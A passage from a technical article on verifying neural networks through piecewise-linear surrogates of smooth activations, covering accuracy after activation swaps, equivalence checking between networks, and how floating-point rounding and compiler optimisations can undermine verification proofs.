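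Mixed-integer solvers can represent a piecewise-linear function exactly, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains, and researchers have worked for decades on how to do it efficiently. In Schwartz and colleagues' encoding, the number of yes-or-no variables grows in proportion to the number of segments, but it can grow more slowly for some curves. *Compact mixed-integer programming relaxations in quadratic optimization* (2020) approximates $x^2$ by repeatedly folding the input interval in half. Each fold needs one yes-or-no variable and doubles the number of segments, so three variables give eight segments. This method relies on the regular shape of $x^2$, and tanh has no equally neat folding.

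Published solver times for different segment counts are scarce. Koksal and Aydin give some for tiny networks with five hidden neurons, trained on a liquid-blending process and a refinery column. They looked for the inputs that minimise an output, which is the calculation a verifier performs to find a worst case. They trained ten networks for each task, and the average times in seconds come to:

| task | exact tanh | 3 segments | 5 segments |
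| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blending | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| refinery column | 11.6 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Part of the difference in solving time between exact tanh and the piecewise-linear versions may be due to the solvers, since the two kinds of problem were solved with different programs. Going from three segments to five had little effect on solving time, and five segments were slower on only 11 of the 20 networks. The extra segments did make the answer more accurate on the first blending network, where the minimum was 0.28 with exact tanh, 0.48 with three segments and 0.30 with five.

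Five neurons are too few to show exponential growth. Schwartz and colleagues saw it in their largest network, which had about 53,000 parameters and predicted power flows in an electricity grid. They tried two to seven segments per curve, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and the queries timed out at all but the smallest segment counts. It is sensible to start with few segments and add more only while $g$ is too inaccurate and the proof still finishes.

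### Past the last knot

The error bounds apply only between the outermost knots. Beyond them, $g$ follows its end slopes, which the designer has to choose. Extending the last segments is the easiest choice but often a bad one, and it is why the earlier tanh surrogate rose above 1. If the leftmost segment of a GELU surrogate joins the curve at −3 and −2, it keeps rising as it extends left and reaches about 0.7 at −20, where GELU is practically zero.

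Koksal and Aydin avoid the problem by requiring every tanh input to stay between −4 and 4. That is reasonable in an optimiser, because its user can choose where to search. In a verifier, the same constraint would exclude every network input that pushes a neuron outside that range, so the proof wouldn't cover those inputs even though the product would still accept them. Schwartz and colleagues instead compute the range of each neuron's input over the allowed region and place the knots to cover it. This is sound inside the region, but it doesn't make $g$ resemble $f$ outside it.

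A better default is to put the outer segments on the curve's asymptotes, as Reggiani and colleagues do unless they note otherwise. Their GELU is exactly 0 on the far left and exactly $z$ on the far right. This adds a little error near the outermost knots. For tanh, the outer segments are flat at −1 and 1, and if they begin at ±4, they stay within 0.0007 of the curve. With the ends fixed this way, $g$ is close to $f$ for every real input to each neuron, so $\varepsilon$ in the recursion holds without a condition on the input range.

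The end slopes also have to match in the verifier's file and the product. A sum of ReLUs includes them automatically. A lookup table that clamps out-of-range inputs to the last knot computes a different function outside its range, even if it agrees with the verified network within it.

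## What changes in accuracy and behaviour when the surrogate runs?

Worst-case bounds usually overstate how much $g$ differs from $f$, so the practical effect of running $g$ has to be measured in experiments. In most of the relevant experiments, engineers replaced smooth activations to make networks run faster or with fewer resources, and measured accuracy without proving anything about the resulting networks. Their results are useful as indirect evidence, but they mostly describe average scores on large models, whereas a team with a proof usually has a small network and cares about individual inputs.

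### Small networks built for verification

Shriver and colleagues come closest to measuring what a network loses when someone rebuilds it for a verifier. They simplified ReLU networks, which is a bigger change than replacing smooth activations with piecewise-linear ones. Their original steering network had a mean squared error of 0.008, and a simplified copy that Reluplex could handle had a mean squared error of 0.062 relative to the original. In the data's units, the copy typically differed from the original by about 0.25 (the square root of 0.062), while the original was typically wrong by about 0.09.

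Reluplex still proved all ten safety properties of this surrogate, in under a minute each. Each property required the network's steering angle to be within 10 degrees of the correct one for images very similar to one test image. The proofs therefore covered ten small regions of the input space of a network that differed greatly from $f$ overall.

In the second case, by contrast, a drone controller called DroNet, the original network had an accuracy of 0.983 at detecting imminent collisions, and the imitation had an accuracy of 0.979 relative to the original. Yet the verifier reported 12 of the 20 properties false. Some of the 12 may have been false alarms, because this verifier overestimates the range of possible outputs. Good average accuracy didn't predict a good proof result, or the reverse, so a team has to check both.

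Another comparison suggests that small networks may lose little accuracy by using piecewise-linear activations. *The limitation of neural nets for approximation and optimization* (2023) trained networks with five activations to approximate the functions in 38 test problems. ReLU and its variants gave the most accurate values, and the sigmoidal activations did worse. Each network was trained with its own activation from the start, so this is evidence for training a ReLU network directly, but it doesn't measure the effect of replacing the activations in a trained tanh network.

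### Swaps made for speed

Reggiani and colleagues tested editing without retraining and describe the effect on accuracy as negligible with 32 segments per curve. They also point out that networks differ in their sensitivity to activation errors, so a good result across hundreds of models doesn't guarantee one for any particular model.

Much coarser replacements can work if the network trains with them. *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) describes a vision network for phones in which the designers replaced the sigmoid with a three-piece version:

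$$\text{hard-sigmoid}(x) = \frac{\min(\max(0,\, x+3),\, 6)}{6}$$

The hard sigmoid differs from the sigmoid by up to about 0.07, but the designers found no discernible difference in accuracy. They also multiplied the hard sigmoid by $x$ to make hard-swish, a replacement for swish (also called SiLU). Between −3 and 3, hard-swish equals $x(x+3)/6$, a parabola, so a verifier for piecewise-linear functions would have to approximate it too.

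Language models provide the most direct before-and-after scores. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, replaced the smooth activations in two open models with ReLU, because ReLU outputs many exact zeros and a computer can skip the multiplications that involve them. They then trained the edited models on another 30 billion tokens (fragments of text) from a large web dataset. The scores are average accuracy across nine tasks, as percentages:

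| model | replaced | before | after swap and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | GELU | 66.8 | 65.2 |
| Llama 7B | SiLU | 68.4 | 67.1 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss may come from the extra training data rather than ReLU. They partly controlled for this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by giving versions with different activations the same extra training. Llama scored 35.1 with SiLU and 34.8 with ReLU. Falcon scored 27.7 with GELU and 27.9 with ReLU, but random guessing scores 25, so Falcon's scores are weak evidence about the effect of ReLU.

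Even after the swap, Llama isn't a piecewise-linear network. Its feed-forward layers are gated, which means that they multiply the activation's output by a second linear function of the same input:

$$y = W_2\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) \odot (W_3 x)\big)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. A product of two linear functions is quadratic, and the model's attention and normalisation layers aren't piecewise linear either. These experiments show how accuracy responds to a different activation function, but they don't produce a $g$ that a complete verifier for piecewise-linear networks could handle.

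### How much does retraining recover?

A common reply to worries about accuracy is that retraining recovers most of the loss. Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, give the numbers to test this. They trained language models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on 47 and 80 billion tokens. Some models used SiLU throughout and others used ReLU throughout. A third group switched randomly between SiLU and ReLU for negative inputs during training, to prepare them for running with ReLU alone. In some of these models, the last 5% of training steps used only ReLU. The table gives the loss on unseen text, where lower is better:

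| training | run with | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| random mix | ReLU | 2.305–2.530 | 2.257–2.889 |
| random mix, then 5% ReLU | ReLU | 2.138–2.148 | 1.992–2.002 |

After the switch to ReLU, the mixed models' loss was 0.18 to 0.92 higher than the SiLU model's without the final ReLU steps, and 0.016 to 0.028 higher with them. Between matching versions, the final steps removed 91% to 97% of the excess. The reply is therefore right about most of the loss, at least for models trained in preparation for the switch, although none of the retrained models fully matched the SiLU model.

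These results also give a reason to train a smooth $f$ first, even if it will be replaced. The models that began with mixed activations and finished on ReLU all did better than the models that used ReLU from the start. At 3 billion parameters, the best of them closed about three quarters of the gap between ReLU and SiLU. This benefit may not carry over to a controller with a few hundred neurons, where the 38-problem comparison favoured ReLU.

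Studies disagree on the size of the original gap. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch and found similar performance with every activation. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports equal loss for ReLU and SiLU in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with slightly better task accuracy for SiLU. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025) found that small models with gated layers learned more slowly with ReLU than with GELU or SiLU. Lomeli and colleagues measured a gap of 0.039 at the smaller size and 0.069 at the larger one.

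*Training nGPT* (2026) also finds a gap that grows with size, with training loss differing by up to 1% between a gated SiLU layer and squared ReLU. This is only indirect evidence, because squared ReLU is curved, not piecewise linear. The paper estimates that the 1% could amount to a 20–25% speed-up in training, so making up even a small difference in loss could take a lot of extra training.

The swaps that need retraining are also the ones that approximate the original activation least closely. ReLU differs from SiLU by up to 0.28, while a piecewise-linear approximation with segments 0.25 wide stays within 0.004 of SiLU between its knots. This smaller error probably explains why Reggiani and colleagues could skip retraining.

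### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose the original network $f$ and the surrogate $g$ each classify 95% of a test set correctly. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on between 0% and 10% of the inputs, but accuracy alone doesn't determine where in that range. Accuracy stays the same even if $g$ corrects 300 of $f$'s mistakes and misclassifies 300 inputs that $f$ got right.

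Averages over several tasks hide similar changes. Falcon's average score fell by 1.6 points, but its score on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, fell by 5.3. Its score on a trivia test rose by 0.1.

In a classifier, $g$ is most likely to disagree with $f$ on inputs where the top two class scores are close. If $g$ changes every class score by at most $d$, it can reduce the winning class's lead by at most $2d$. With $d = 0.1$, a class that leads by 0.5 in $f$ still wins in $g$, but a class that leads by 0.15 may lose. These close calls are often the difficult cases that a test team has spent the most time on.

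### Checking that two networks agree

Equivalence checking tries to prove a limit on how much two networks' outputs can differ for any input in a region. Bounding each network separately gives too loose a limit because it ignores the fact that both receive the same input. For example, if two identical networks can each output anything between 0 and 1, subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 1 in either direction. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example with two identical networks where tracking the difference directly yields exactly 0.

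VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, tracks the difference from layer to layer. If $a$ and $\hat a$ are the values that enter the same layer of the two networks, with weights $W$ and $\hat W$ and constants $b$ and $\hat b$, then the weighted sums differ by

$$(Wa + b) - (\hat W \hat a + \hat b) = W(a - \hat a) + (W - \hat W)\,\hat a + (b - \hat b)$$

The first term carries forward the difference so far, and the other terms add the difference introduced by this layer. The tool then calculates how the activation function changes the difference. Each ReLU in a pair can be always on, always off or undecided, which gives nine combinations. In six of them the resulting difference has an exact linear form, and in the other three the tool encloses the possible differences.

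Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on networks with some nodes removed to save computation. One set came from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five hidden layers of 50 nodes, from which 5–30% of the nodes were removed. VeryDiff had two minutes per query to check whether the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original's. It proved 150 cases equivalent and found counterexamples in 153, so about half of the queries it settled had a difference of more than 0.05 somewhere in the region. α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved 121 cases equivalent and found counterexamples in 150. On handwritten-digit networks, VeryDiff proved 352 cases equivalent against 175 for α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 against 62.

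An edited surrogate should suit this method because it keeps the weights of $f$, so the last two terms of the formula vanish. But VeryDiff handles only ReLU networks of equal depth, so comparing a smooth $f$ with $g$ requires new rules for the activation step. The largest networks tested had three hidden layers of 1,024 nodes, far smaller than a language model. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe relational verification, which reasons about several network runs at once, as "much underexplored".

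Proving that two classifiers choose the same class throughout a large region is usually hopeless, because some inputs will be close to a tie between classes. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network's confidence is at least some threshold $\delta$. On small networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved such agreement in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18.

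If only $g$ runs, the product cannot determine whether the guarantee covers the current input, because the guarantee applies when $f$ is confident and the product never computes $f$. Swapping the roles of the two networks fixes this, but the checker would then have to prove that $f$ predicts the same class wherever $g$ is confident.

### Slopes, distant inputs and confidence

Straight segments copy a curve's height much better than its slope. A segment that meets the curve at both ends has the curve's average slope over that interval, so with segment width $h$ the slope error satisfies

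$$|\sigma'(z) - \hat\sigma'(z)| \;\le\; \frac{h\,\max|\sigma''|}{2}$$

For tanh with $h = 0.25$, the height is wrong by at most 0.006, but the slope can be wrong by almost 0.1. Halving $h$ divides the height error by four but the slope error only by two. The slope also jumps at each knot. In the two-node tanh surrogate from earlier, it drops from 0.76 to 0.20 at an input of 1, where the true slope is 0.42.

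The surrogate's abrupt changes in slope don't matter much if the product only reads the network's output, because $g$ is continuous. They can matter a lot if a controller or optimiser differentiates the network. A controller that sets its response from the slope would change that response almost fourfold as the input crossed 1, and might switch back and forth if the input hovered there. An optimiser that relies on second derivatives gets zero on every segment, even where the original network is curved.

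Smooth networks aren't always a good source of derivatives either. *The limitation of neural nets for approximation and optimization* found in its 38-problem comparison that ReLU and its variants gave the most accurate values and slopes, and that sigmoidal networks also captured curvature poorly. So before rejecting $g$ because of its derivatives, a team should check whether those of $f$ were accurate enough to be worth preserving.

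Far from the training data, a surrogate with flat ends loses the differences between extreme inputs, even if those ends are set at the sigmoid's limits. The sigmoid keeps rising, from about 0.9975 at 6 to 0.9997 at 8, while a surrogate that is flat beyond 5 gives the same value for both. *Exact signal recovery from generative priors with sigmoid output activation* (2026) states that a piecewise-linear function can match the sigmoid's changes to within a fixed percentage on a bounded interval, using a number of pieces proportional to the interval's length, but that no finite number of pieces can do so on the whole line. A difference of 0.002 is usually harmless, but the flatness matters if other software uses the output to rank extreme cases, because $g$ produces ties where $f$ had an order, or if an optimiser starts on the flat part, where the slope is zero.

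Confidences can also shift without changing any classification. A classifier usually turns its class scores into confidences with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to add up to 1. If each score changes by at most $d$, the odds of the winning class change by a factor of at most $e^{2d}$. With $d = 0.1$, a confidence of 0.90 in $f$ can be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.92 in $g$. If the product sends a case to a human whenever confidence falls below 0.90, $g$ will send different cases from $f$, even if the two networks always agree on the class. The threshold then needs to be reset using $g$'s confidences.

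### Robustness to perturbed inputs

Attackers can often make a network misclassify an image with changes too small to notice. Adversarial training defends against this by searching for such changes and training the network to classify the altered images correctly. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) presents evidence that ReLU weakens this defence because the abrupt change in its slope at zero makes gradients less useful for both the search and the weight updates. Replacing ReLU with smooth activations raised the robustness of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from 33.0% to 42.3% on ImageNet photos and improved its accuracy on unaltered images by 0.9%.

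$g$ need not lose those nine points, because the benefit arises during training and a surrogate that keeps the weights of $f$ already has it. If the class scores of $g$ stay within $d$ of those of $f$, then $g$ also resists any attack that leaves the correct class more than $2d$ ahead in $f$. The risk is greater when a team trains $g$ as a ReLU network from the start or retrains it after a coarse swap. The team could then search for attacks on the smooth $f$ and train $g$ to resist them, though it would take an experiment to find out whether this preserves the full benefit.

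Robustness tests can make $g$ look safer than it is. Many attack programs use the network's gradient to find harmful input changes, and the gradient is zero on a flat segment. The search can then stall and miss a harmful change that exists. Trying the attacks that worked on $f$ against $g$ is a quick extra check. For small networks, a complete verifier avoids the problem because it doesn't need to follow gradients.

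A robustness proof for $g$ can also extend beyond the neighbourhoods of chosen test images. Fukuda and colleagues study global robustness, which requires any two sufficiently similar inputs in a region to give similar outputs. They tested their method, which is sound but incomplete, on 817 problems, including aircraft collision avoidance and traffic-sign recognition.

### What has to be tested again

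Tests and operating experience gathered on $f$ support $g$ only as far as the two networks are known to agree. If a failure depends only on the input and the network's output, then

$$P(g \text{ fails}) \;\le\; P(f \text{ fails}) + P(f \text{ and } g \text{ disagree})$$

Suppose years of use have shown that $f$ fails on fewer than one input in a million. The team compares $f$ and $g$ on 10,000 independent inputs and finds no disagreement. By a standard rule of thumb, this shows with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 3 in 10,000. The resulting bound on $g$'s failure rate is about 300 times the bound for $f$. Showing with the same confidence that the disagreement rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent inputs with no disagreements.

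A team can compare the two networks by replaying unlabelled recordings through both and examining only the cases where they differ. For a numerical output, the team must first decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so an hour of video contains far fewer independent inputs than frames.

Replay is weaker evidence for a controller, because a controller's outputs affect its later inputs. If $g$ steers slightly further left than $f$, the vehicle soon reaches positions that aren't in the logs from $f$. Small differences at each step can build up into a different route, or the vehicle's dynamics can damp them. To find out which happens, the team has to run $g$ in the loop, starting in simulation.

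## Does the proof survive compilation and floating-point execution?

A proof about $g$ carries over to the running program if the margin is larger than the error that finite-precision arithmetic can add to the output. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the margin can easily be thousands of times larger than this error. But most verifiers don't check this, and the error depends on details that the network file leaves out, such as the order in which the program adds numbers.

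### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent, much like a number in scientific notation. Single precision, the 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits, double precision has 53, and half precision has 11. Single precision is the usual default in the main machine-learning libraries, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025).

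After every addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest number that the format can hold. Leaving aside results extremely close to zero and results too large for the format, this means that

$$\mathrm{fl}(x \circ y) = (x \circ y)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u$$

where $\circ$ is a basic operation, $\mathrm{fl}$ marks the computed result, and $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives $u$ as $2^{-24}$ for single precision (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$), $2^{-53}$ for double and $2^{-11}$ for half.

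Szász and colleagues use a small sum to show what rounding can do:

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

In single precision, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0 instead of 1. Single precision can hold every whole number up to $2^{24}$ (16,777,216), but the next number it can hold is $2^{24} + 2$. The exact value of $2^{24} + 1$ lies halfway between the two, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to $2^{24}$. The result is 1 in double precision, or in single precision if the program subtracts first and then adds the 1.

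Less extreme numbers lose digits in the same way. In single precision, $1000 + 0.1 - 1000$ gives about 0.09998. Each operation has a relative error of at most $6 \times 10^{-8}$, but the answer is off by about one part in 4,000 because the rounding happened when the running total was near 1,000.

A neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs, so the same thing can happen inside a network. Again leaving aside numbers extremely close to zero, the standard bound for a sum of $n$ products is

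$$|\text{computed sum} - \text{exact sum}| \;\le\; \gamma_n \sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j z_j|, \qquad \gamma_n = (1+u)^n - 1 \approx nu$$

For 100 products in single precision, $\gamma_n$ is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$. The right-hand side adds up the absolute values of the products, so a neuron whose large positive and negative products almost cancel can have a large error relative to its output.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the product

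A verifier is also a program, and its rounding errors can make it wrong about $g$ even when $g$ is treated as a function over the real numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, point out that SMT solvers can in principle reason exactly, but the ones used on neural networks compute in floating point for speed, as mixed-integer solvers usually do. Two well-established remedies are to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or to calculate with exact fractions.

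Neither remedy deals with rounding in the deployed network, because even a verifier that never rounds analyzes the network as if it ran in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard found that a complete verifier could certify an image as robust even though the running network classified a permitted variation of it differently.

Murray separated the two problems by testing a verifier that calculates in exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. The verifier computes the fastest rate at which the gap between two class scores can shrink as the input changes. It certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than that rate multiplied by the largest permitted change. This method is deliberately cautious, since most networks never change at their fastest rate throughout a region, so it seemed possible that the extra margin would cover any rounding error in the deployed network.

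The proof did not always survive. For each of three ordinary image classifiers running in single precision, Murray collected 30 certified inputs for which the program gave a different class to a point within the permitted distance. Those distances were only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, while the standard distances for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. A search around every certified test image at the standard distances found no such failure. The search could have missed some, so this is good evidence, but not proof, that none exist around those images.

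Failures appeared at smaller distances in more precise formats. The distances ranged from about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ in half precision, and from $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ in double precision. So a certificate that is safe in practice for one format may not be safe for another, even with the same network and proof.

These results are especially relevant to $g$ because its main attraction is that complete verification applies to it. A complete verifier adds no safety margin, so it can prove a property that holds too narrowly to tolerate rounding error.

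### When do the verifier's bounds cover the running program?

Szász and colleagues describe a deployment environment that may vary from run to run, for instance because parallel processors combine partial results in whatever order they finish. The same input can then produce different outputs, and a practically sound verifier has to cover all of them.

Their theory concerns interval arithmetic, which many verifiers use somewhere in their calculations. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound and rounds the bounds outwards at every step. Applied to the earlier sum in single precision, it gives:

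| order | running program | interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ | 0 | [0, 2] |
| $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ | 1 | [1, 1] |

In the top row, $2^{24} + 1$ lies between two numbers that the format can hold, so the interval includes both. Both intervals contain the exact answer, 1, and each contains the result of a program that adds in the same order. But a verifier that subtracts first would report that the output is exactly 1, while a program that adds the 1 first would return 0.

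Szász and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Outward-rounded intervals always contain the exact value. They also contain the running program's output if the verifier uses the program's operation order, precision and rounding rules. If the program might use any order, a verifier that uses only one can miss a possible output.

The top row's interval covers both results, so one option is to choose a particularly cautious order, but no simple rule is known for finding one. Szász and colleagues prove that neither adding the numbers from largest to smallest nor sorting them by absolute size always works. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, because a closely related problem is.

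Verifiers that track how neurons depend on one another give much tighter bounds on a whole network than plain interval arithmetic does. But on a simple sum of constants, they either reduce to interval arithmetic or produce slightly wider intervals, and they share its weakness. Szász and colleagues tested eight published verifiers on specially built networks, and none covered every output that a deployed network could produce.

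An error bound can be proved even for a program whose operation order is unknown. The results of Szász and colleagues concern intervals calculated along one particular order, but the bound with $\gamma_n$ holds for every order, as Murray notes, so it covers a program that changes its order between runs. It still requires the format to be known, each operation to round in the standard way and no result to overflow. Because it allows for the worst order and the worst rounding at every step, it can be much larger than the actual error.

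The file that the verifier reads usually doesn't specify how the network will be compiled and executed. Manino and colleagues observe that ONNX and similar formats don't contain enough detail to describe the implementation. Two teams could compile the same verified ONNX file for different chips and ship programs that give slightly different outputs.

### What compilers change

Most compiler optimisations rely on the rules of ordinary algebra, under which the optimised formula equals the original. A proof about $g$ over the real numbers therefore applies to both versions, but the two can give different results in floating-point arithmetic.

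A deep-learning compiler turns a network file into a program for a particular chip. It often merges neighbouring operations, which saves trips to memory, and works out constants in advance. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show both in a tiny network. The compiler turned

$$\frac{(0.1x + 0.3) - 0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \qquad \text{into} \qquad 0.1x + 0.2$$

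At $x = 0$, the original formula gives about 0.20000002 in single precision, because neither 0.3 nor 0.1 can be stored exactly. The merged formula gives 0.20000000 if the compiler stores the single-precision number closest to 0.2. Whether it does depends on the precision it uses to subtract 0.1 from 0.3.

Compilers also split long sums so that several processor cores, or several lanes of one core, can work on them at once. This can change the result. Adding $2^{24}$, 1, 1 and 1 from left to right in single precision gives $2^{24}$, because each 1 is lost to rounding. If one core adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, the second core gets 2, which is not lost when the results are combined, so the total is $2^{24} + 2$.

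General-purpose C compilers are more conservative by default. GCC normally keeps the order of additions in the source code, but the option `-ffast-math` lets it rearrange them. According to *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021), the option turns on a group of settings. One of them lets the compiler assume that no calculation produces infinity or "not a number", the special value for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The compiler may then delete a safety check that looks for those values in the network's output.

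Some compilers enable fused multiply-add by default. It computes $a \times b + c$ in one instruction with one rounding, where separate instructions would round twice. Suppose $a = b = 1 + 2^{-12}$ and $c = -(1 + 2^{-11})$. The exact answer is $2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. In single precision, separate instructions round the product to $1 + 2^{-11}$ and return 0, while the fused instruction returns the exact answer. If the result then goes into a ReLU, the node is off with separate instructions and barely on with the fused one.

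According to Intel's C++ compiler manual, fused operations may give more precise results than separate ones, and the compiler uses them unless its strict floating-point model is selected. GCC also fuses by default where the hardware supports it. In a 2023 GCC mailing list discussion, *Should -ffp-contract=off the default on GCC?*, a developer traced differences in an application on 64-bit ARM processors to this default and had to turn it off and rebuild everything.

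*Concerns regarding the -ffp-contract=fast default* (Florian, 2023) describes package maintainers who had disabled test suites or turned fusing off because the failures didn't occur on x86-64. A team that tests $g$ on a desktop computer and ships it on an ARM chip could likewise see failures that didn't appear in testing, even with identical source code. The extra precision of fused operations doesn't remove the problem, because a verifier that follows the unfused calculation isn't guaranteed to cover the fused one.

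Some processors keep intermediate results in a wider format than the program specifies. The older floating-point unit in Intel-compatible processors has 80-bit registers with 64 significant bits. On such a unit, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 1 if the intermediate result stays in a register, and 0 if the compiler saves it to memory as a 32-bit number. Changing the optimisation setting, or even unrelated code nearby, can therefore change the result. Modern accelerators often use a wider format for intermediate results by design, multiplying half-precision numbers and adding the products in single precision.

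A library may also use a different algorithm for the same layer. Convolution, the main operation in image networks, has fast versions, such as the Winograd method, that need fewer multiplications. Manino and colleagues list these among the calculations where accumulated rounding errors make the output depend on the optimisation used.

None of these changes is a compiler bug in the usual sense. To satisfy the condition of Szász and colleagues, a team would need to know what the compiler produced for the exact target and check again after every update to the compiler, library or hardware.

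### How much do compiled networks deviate?

Chen and colleagues measured how much compilation changes the outputs of ordinary networks. They compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each for an Intel CPU and an Nvidia GPU, which gave 18 combinations. For each combination, they ran 100 randomly chosen test images through the original and compiled networks and recorded the largest difference in the outputs. This difference was never zero, and they report values between about $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$. The predicted label stayed the same for every image.

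If none of 100 images changes label, the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing $f$ and $g$ implies only that fewer than about 3% of images do. The paper's results on full test sets of 10,000 images each are more informative. For ordinary networks, the original and compiled versions chose the same label for 99.94% to 100% of the images, so at most about six images changed label in any combination.

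Six is very few, but more than expected from deviations of a millionth. If the top class led by less than 0.1 in 1% of images, and those leads were spread evenly, a lead below two millionths would occur in about one image in 5 million. Some images outside the samples of 100 probably had larger deviations. The smallest reported deviations are also surprisingly small for single precision, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The label counts are therefore safer to rely on than the exact sizes of the deviations.

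These experiments compare two programs with each other, not with the network over the real numbers, which is what the verifier's proof is about. They would miss a rounding error that both programs made.

Chen and colleagues also searched for inputs whose label changes when a model is compiled. They took 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and compiled them unmodified with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU. They adjusted the pixels of photographs until the model's two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the label. It changed the label of some inputs in 31 of the 100 models.

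This result is less alarming than the count makes it seem. Any classifier with continuous scores has inputs where two classes tie, and near a tie even a tiny deviation can change the predicted class. The adjusted images also may not resemble anything a camera would record. The same search would presumably succeed on many surrogates and many networks that used ReLU from the start.

A proof with a margin rules out such inputs in its region. If the verifier has shown that the correct class leads by more than $m$ everywhere in the region, and each of the running program's scores is within $m/2$ of the exact one, compilation can't change the label there. The 31 models show what can happen where no proof applies, or where the proof has almost no margin.

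### Comparing the margin with the rounding error

The two-node tanh surrogate from earlier meets its limit of 0.87 for inputs from 0 to 1.5 with a margin of about 0.007. To compute its output, the program rounds the two coefficients, 0.7616 and 0.5592, when it stores them, then rounds two products and a final difference. (In the second case, where $x$ is between 1 and 1.5, subtracting 1 from $x$ is exact.) The values involved are at most 1.15. Adding up the worst case for every rounding at the top of the region gives about $3.7u$, which depends on the format as follows:

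| format | $u$ | worst-case error | compared with the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| double | $1.1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $4 \times 10^{-16}$ | negligible |
| single | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | about 30,000 times smaller |
| half | $4.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.0018 | about a quarter |
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.014 | about twice as large |

The last format, bfloat16, is a 16-bit format from Google with only 8 significant binary digits. With standard rounding at each step, a bfloat16 program returns about 0.859 for an input of 1.5, which is still within the limit. The margin is too small to guarantee this by itself, so someone would have to analyse the program more closely. In single precision, the proof holds by a wide margin, and would still hold after any of the compiler changes described above.

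The bound on rounding error grows with the size of the network, and the recursion used earlier for the approximation error also gives this bound. If each neuron has 100 inputs between −1 and 1 and absolute weights that total at most 3, rounding in each layer adds an error of at most about $100u \times 3$, or $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ in single precision, and the layer can triple the error that reaches it. After three layers the bound is about 0.0002. Running $g$ removes the approximation error, whose bound for the same weights and depth was 0.078, more than 300 times larger.

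In half precision, however, the same calculation gives a rounding bound of about 1.9 after three layers, far more than the approximation error. Murray likewise found that worst-case rounding bounds in half precision were too large to certify any input. Adding the products in single precision, as many accelerators do, would shrink the error considerably.

In a deep network, the rounding-error bound can also exceed the margin. After ten layers, the single-precision bound in this example is about 0.5, so a margin of 0.007 is too small to extend the proof to the running program. The actual error is probably much smaller, as the measurements suggest, because the bound is loose for the same reasons as the approximation-error bound and real rounding errors mostly cancel. Deploying a deep network therefore means either trusting that the error is small or finding a tighter bound.

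### A property with no margin

For inputs between 0 and 1.5, the largest output of the two-node surrogate is exactly 0.8628, at an input of 1.5. A complete verifier would correctly prove that the output never exceeds 0.8628. Yet a single-precision program that follows the formula returns about 0.862800002 at that input, which exceeds the proven bound by about two billionths.

An excess of two billionths in a steering angle is harmless unless other software does something abrupt at the limit, such as handing control to a backup system. The excess also matters in a classifier, where the label depends only on which score is larger. Szász and colleagues mention a related case in which rounding turns a small difference between two scores into exactly zero. The outcome then depends on how the program breaks ties, which the mathematical property may not specify.

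Properties with almost no margin are easy to create by accident. An engineer might ask the verifier for the worst output and then use that number as the required limit. Or a team might look for the largest input change a classifier can withstand by increasing the change until the proof fails, which leaves the last successful proof very close to failure. The verifier returns the same result in these cases as it does when the margin is 0.007, so engineers need the worst output to tell whether the proof will survive rounding.

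Rounding error also depends on the size of the intermediate values. A margin of 0.007 is ample when the values inside the network are around 1. But if some are around 100,000 and cancel before the output, single precision rounds each by up to 0.004, and two such errors can together exceed the margin.

### Is $g$ better placed than $f$?

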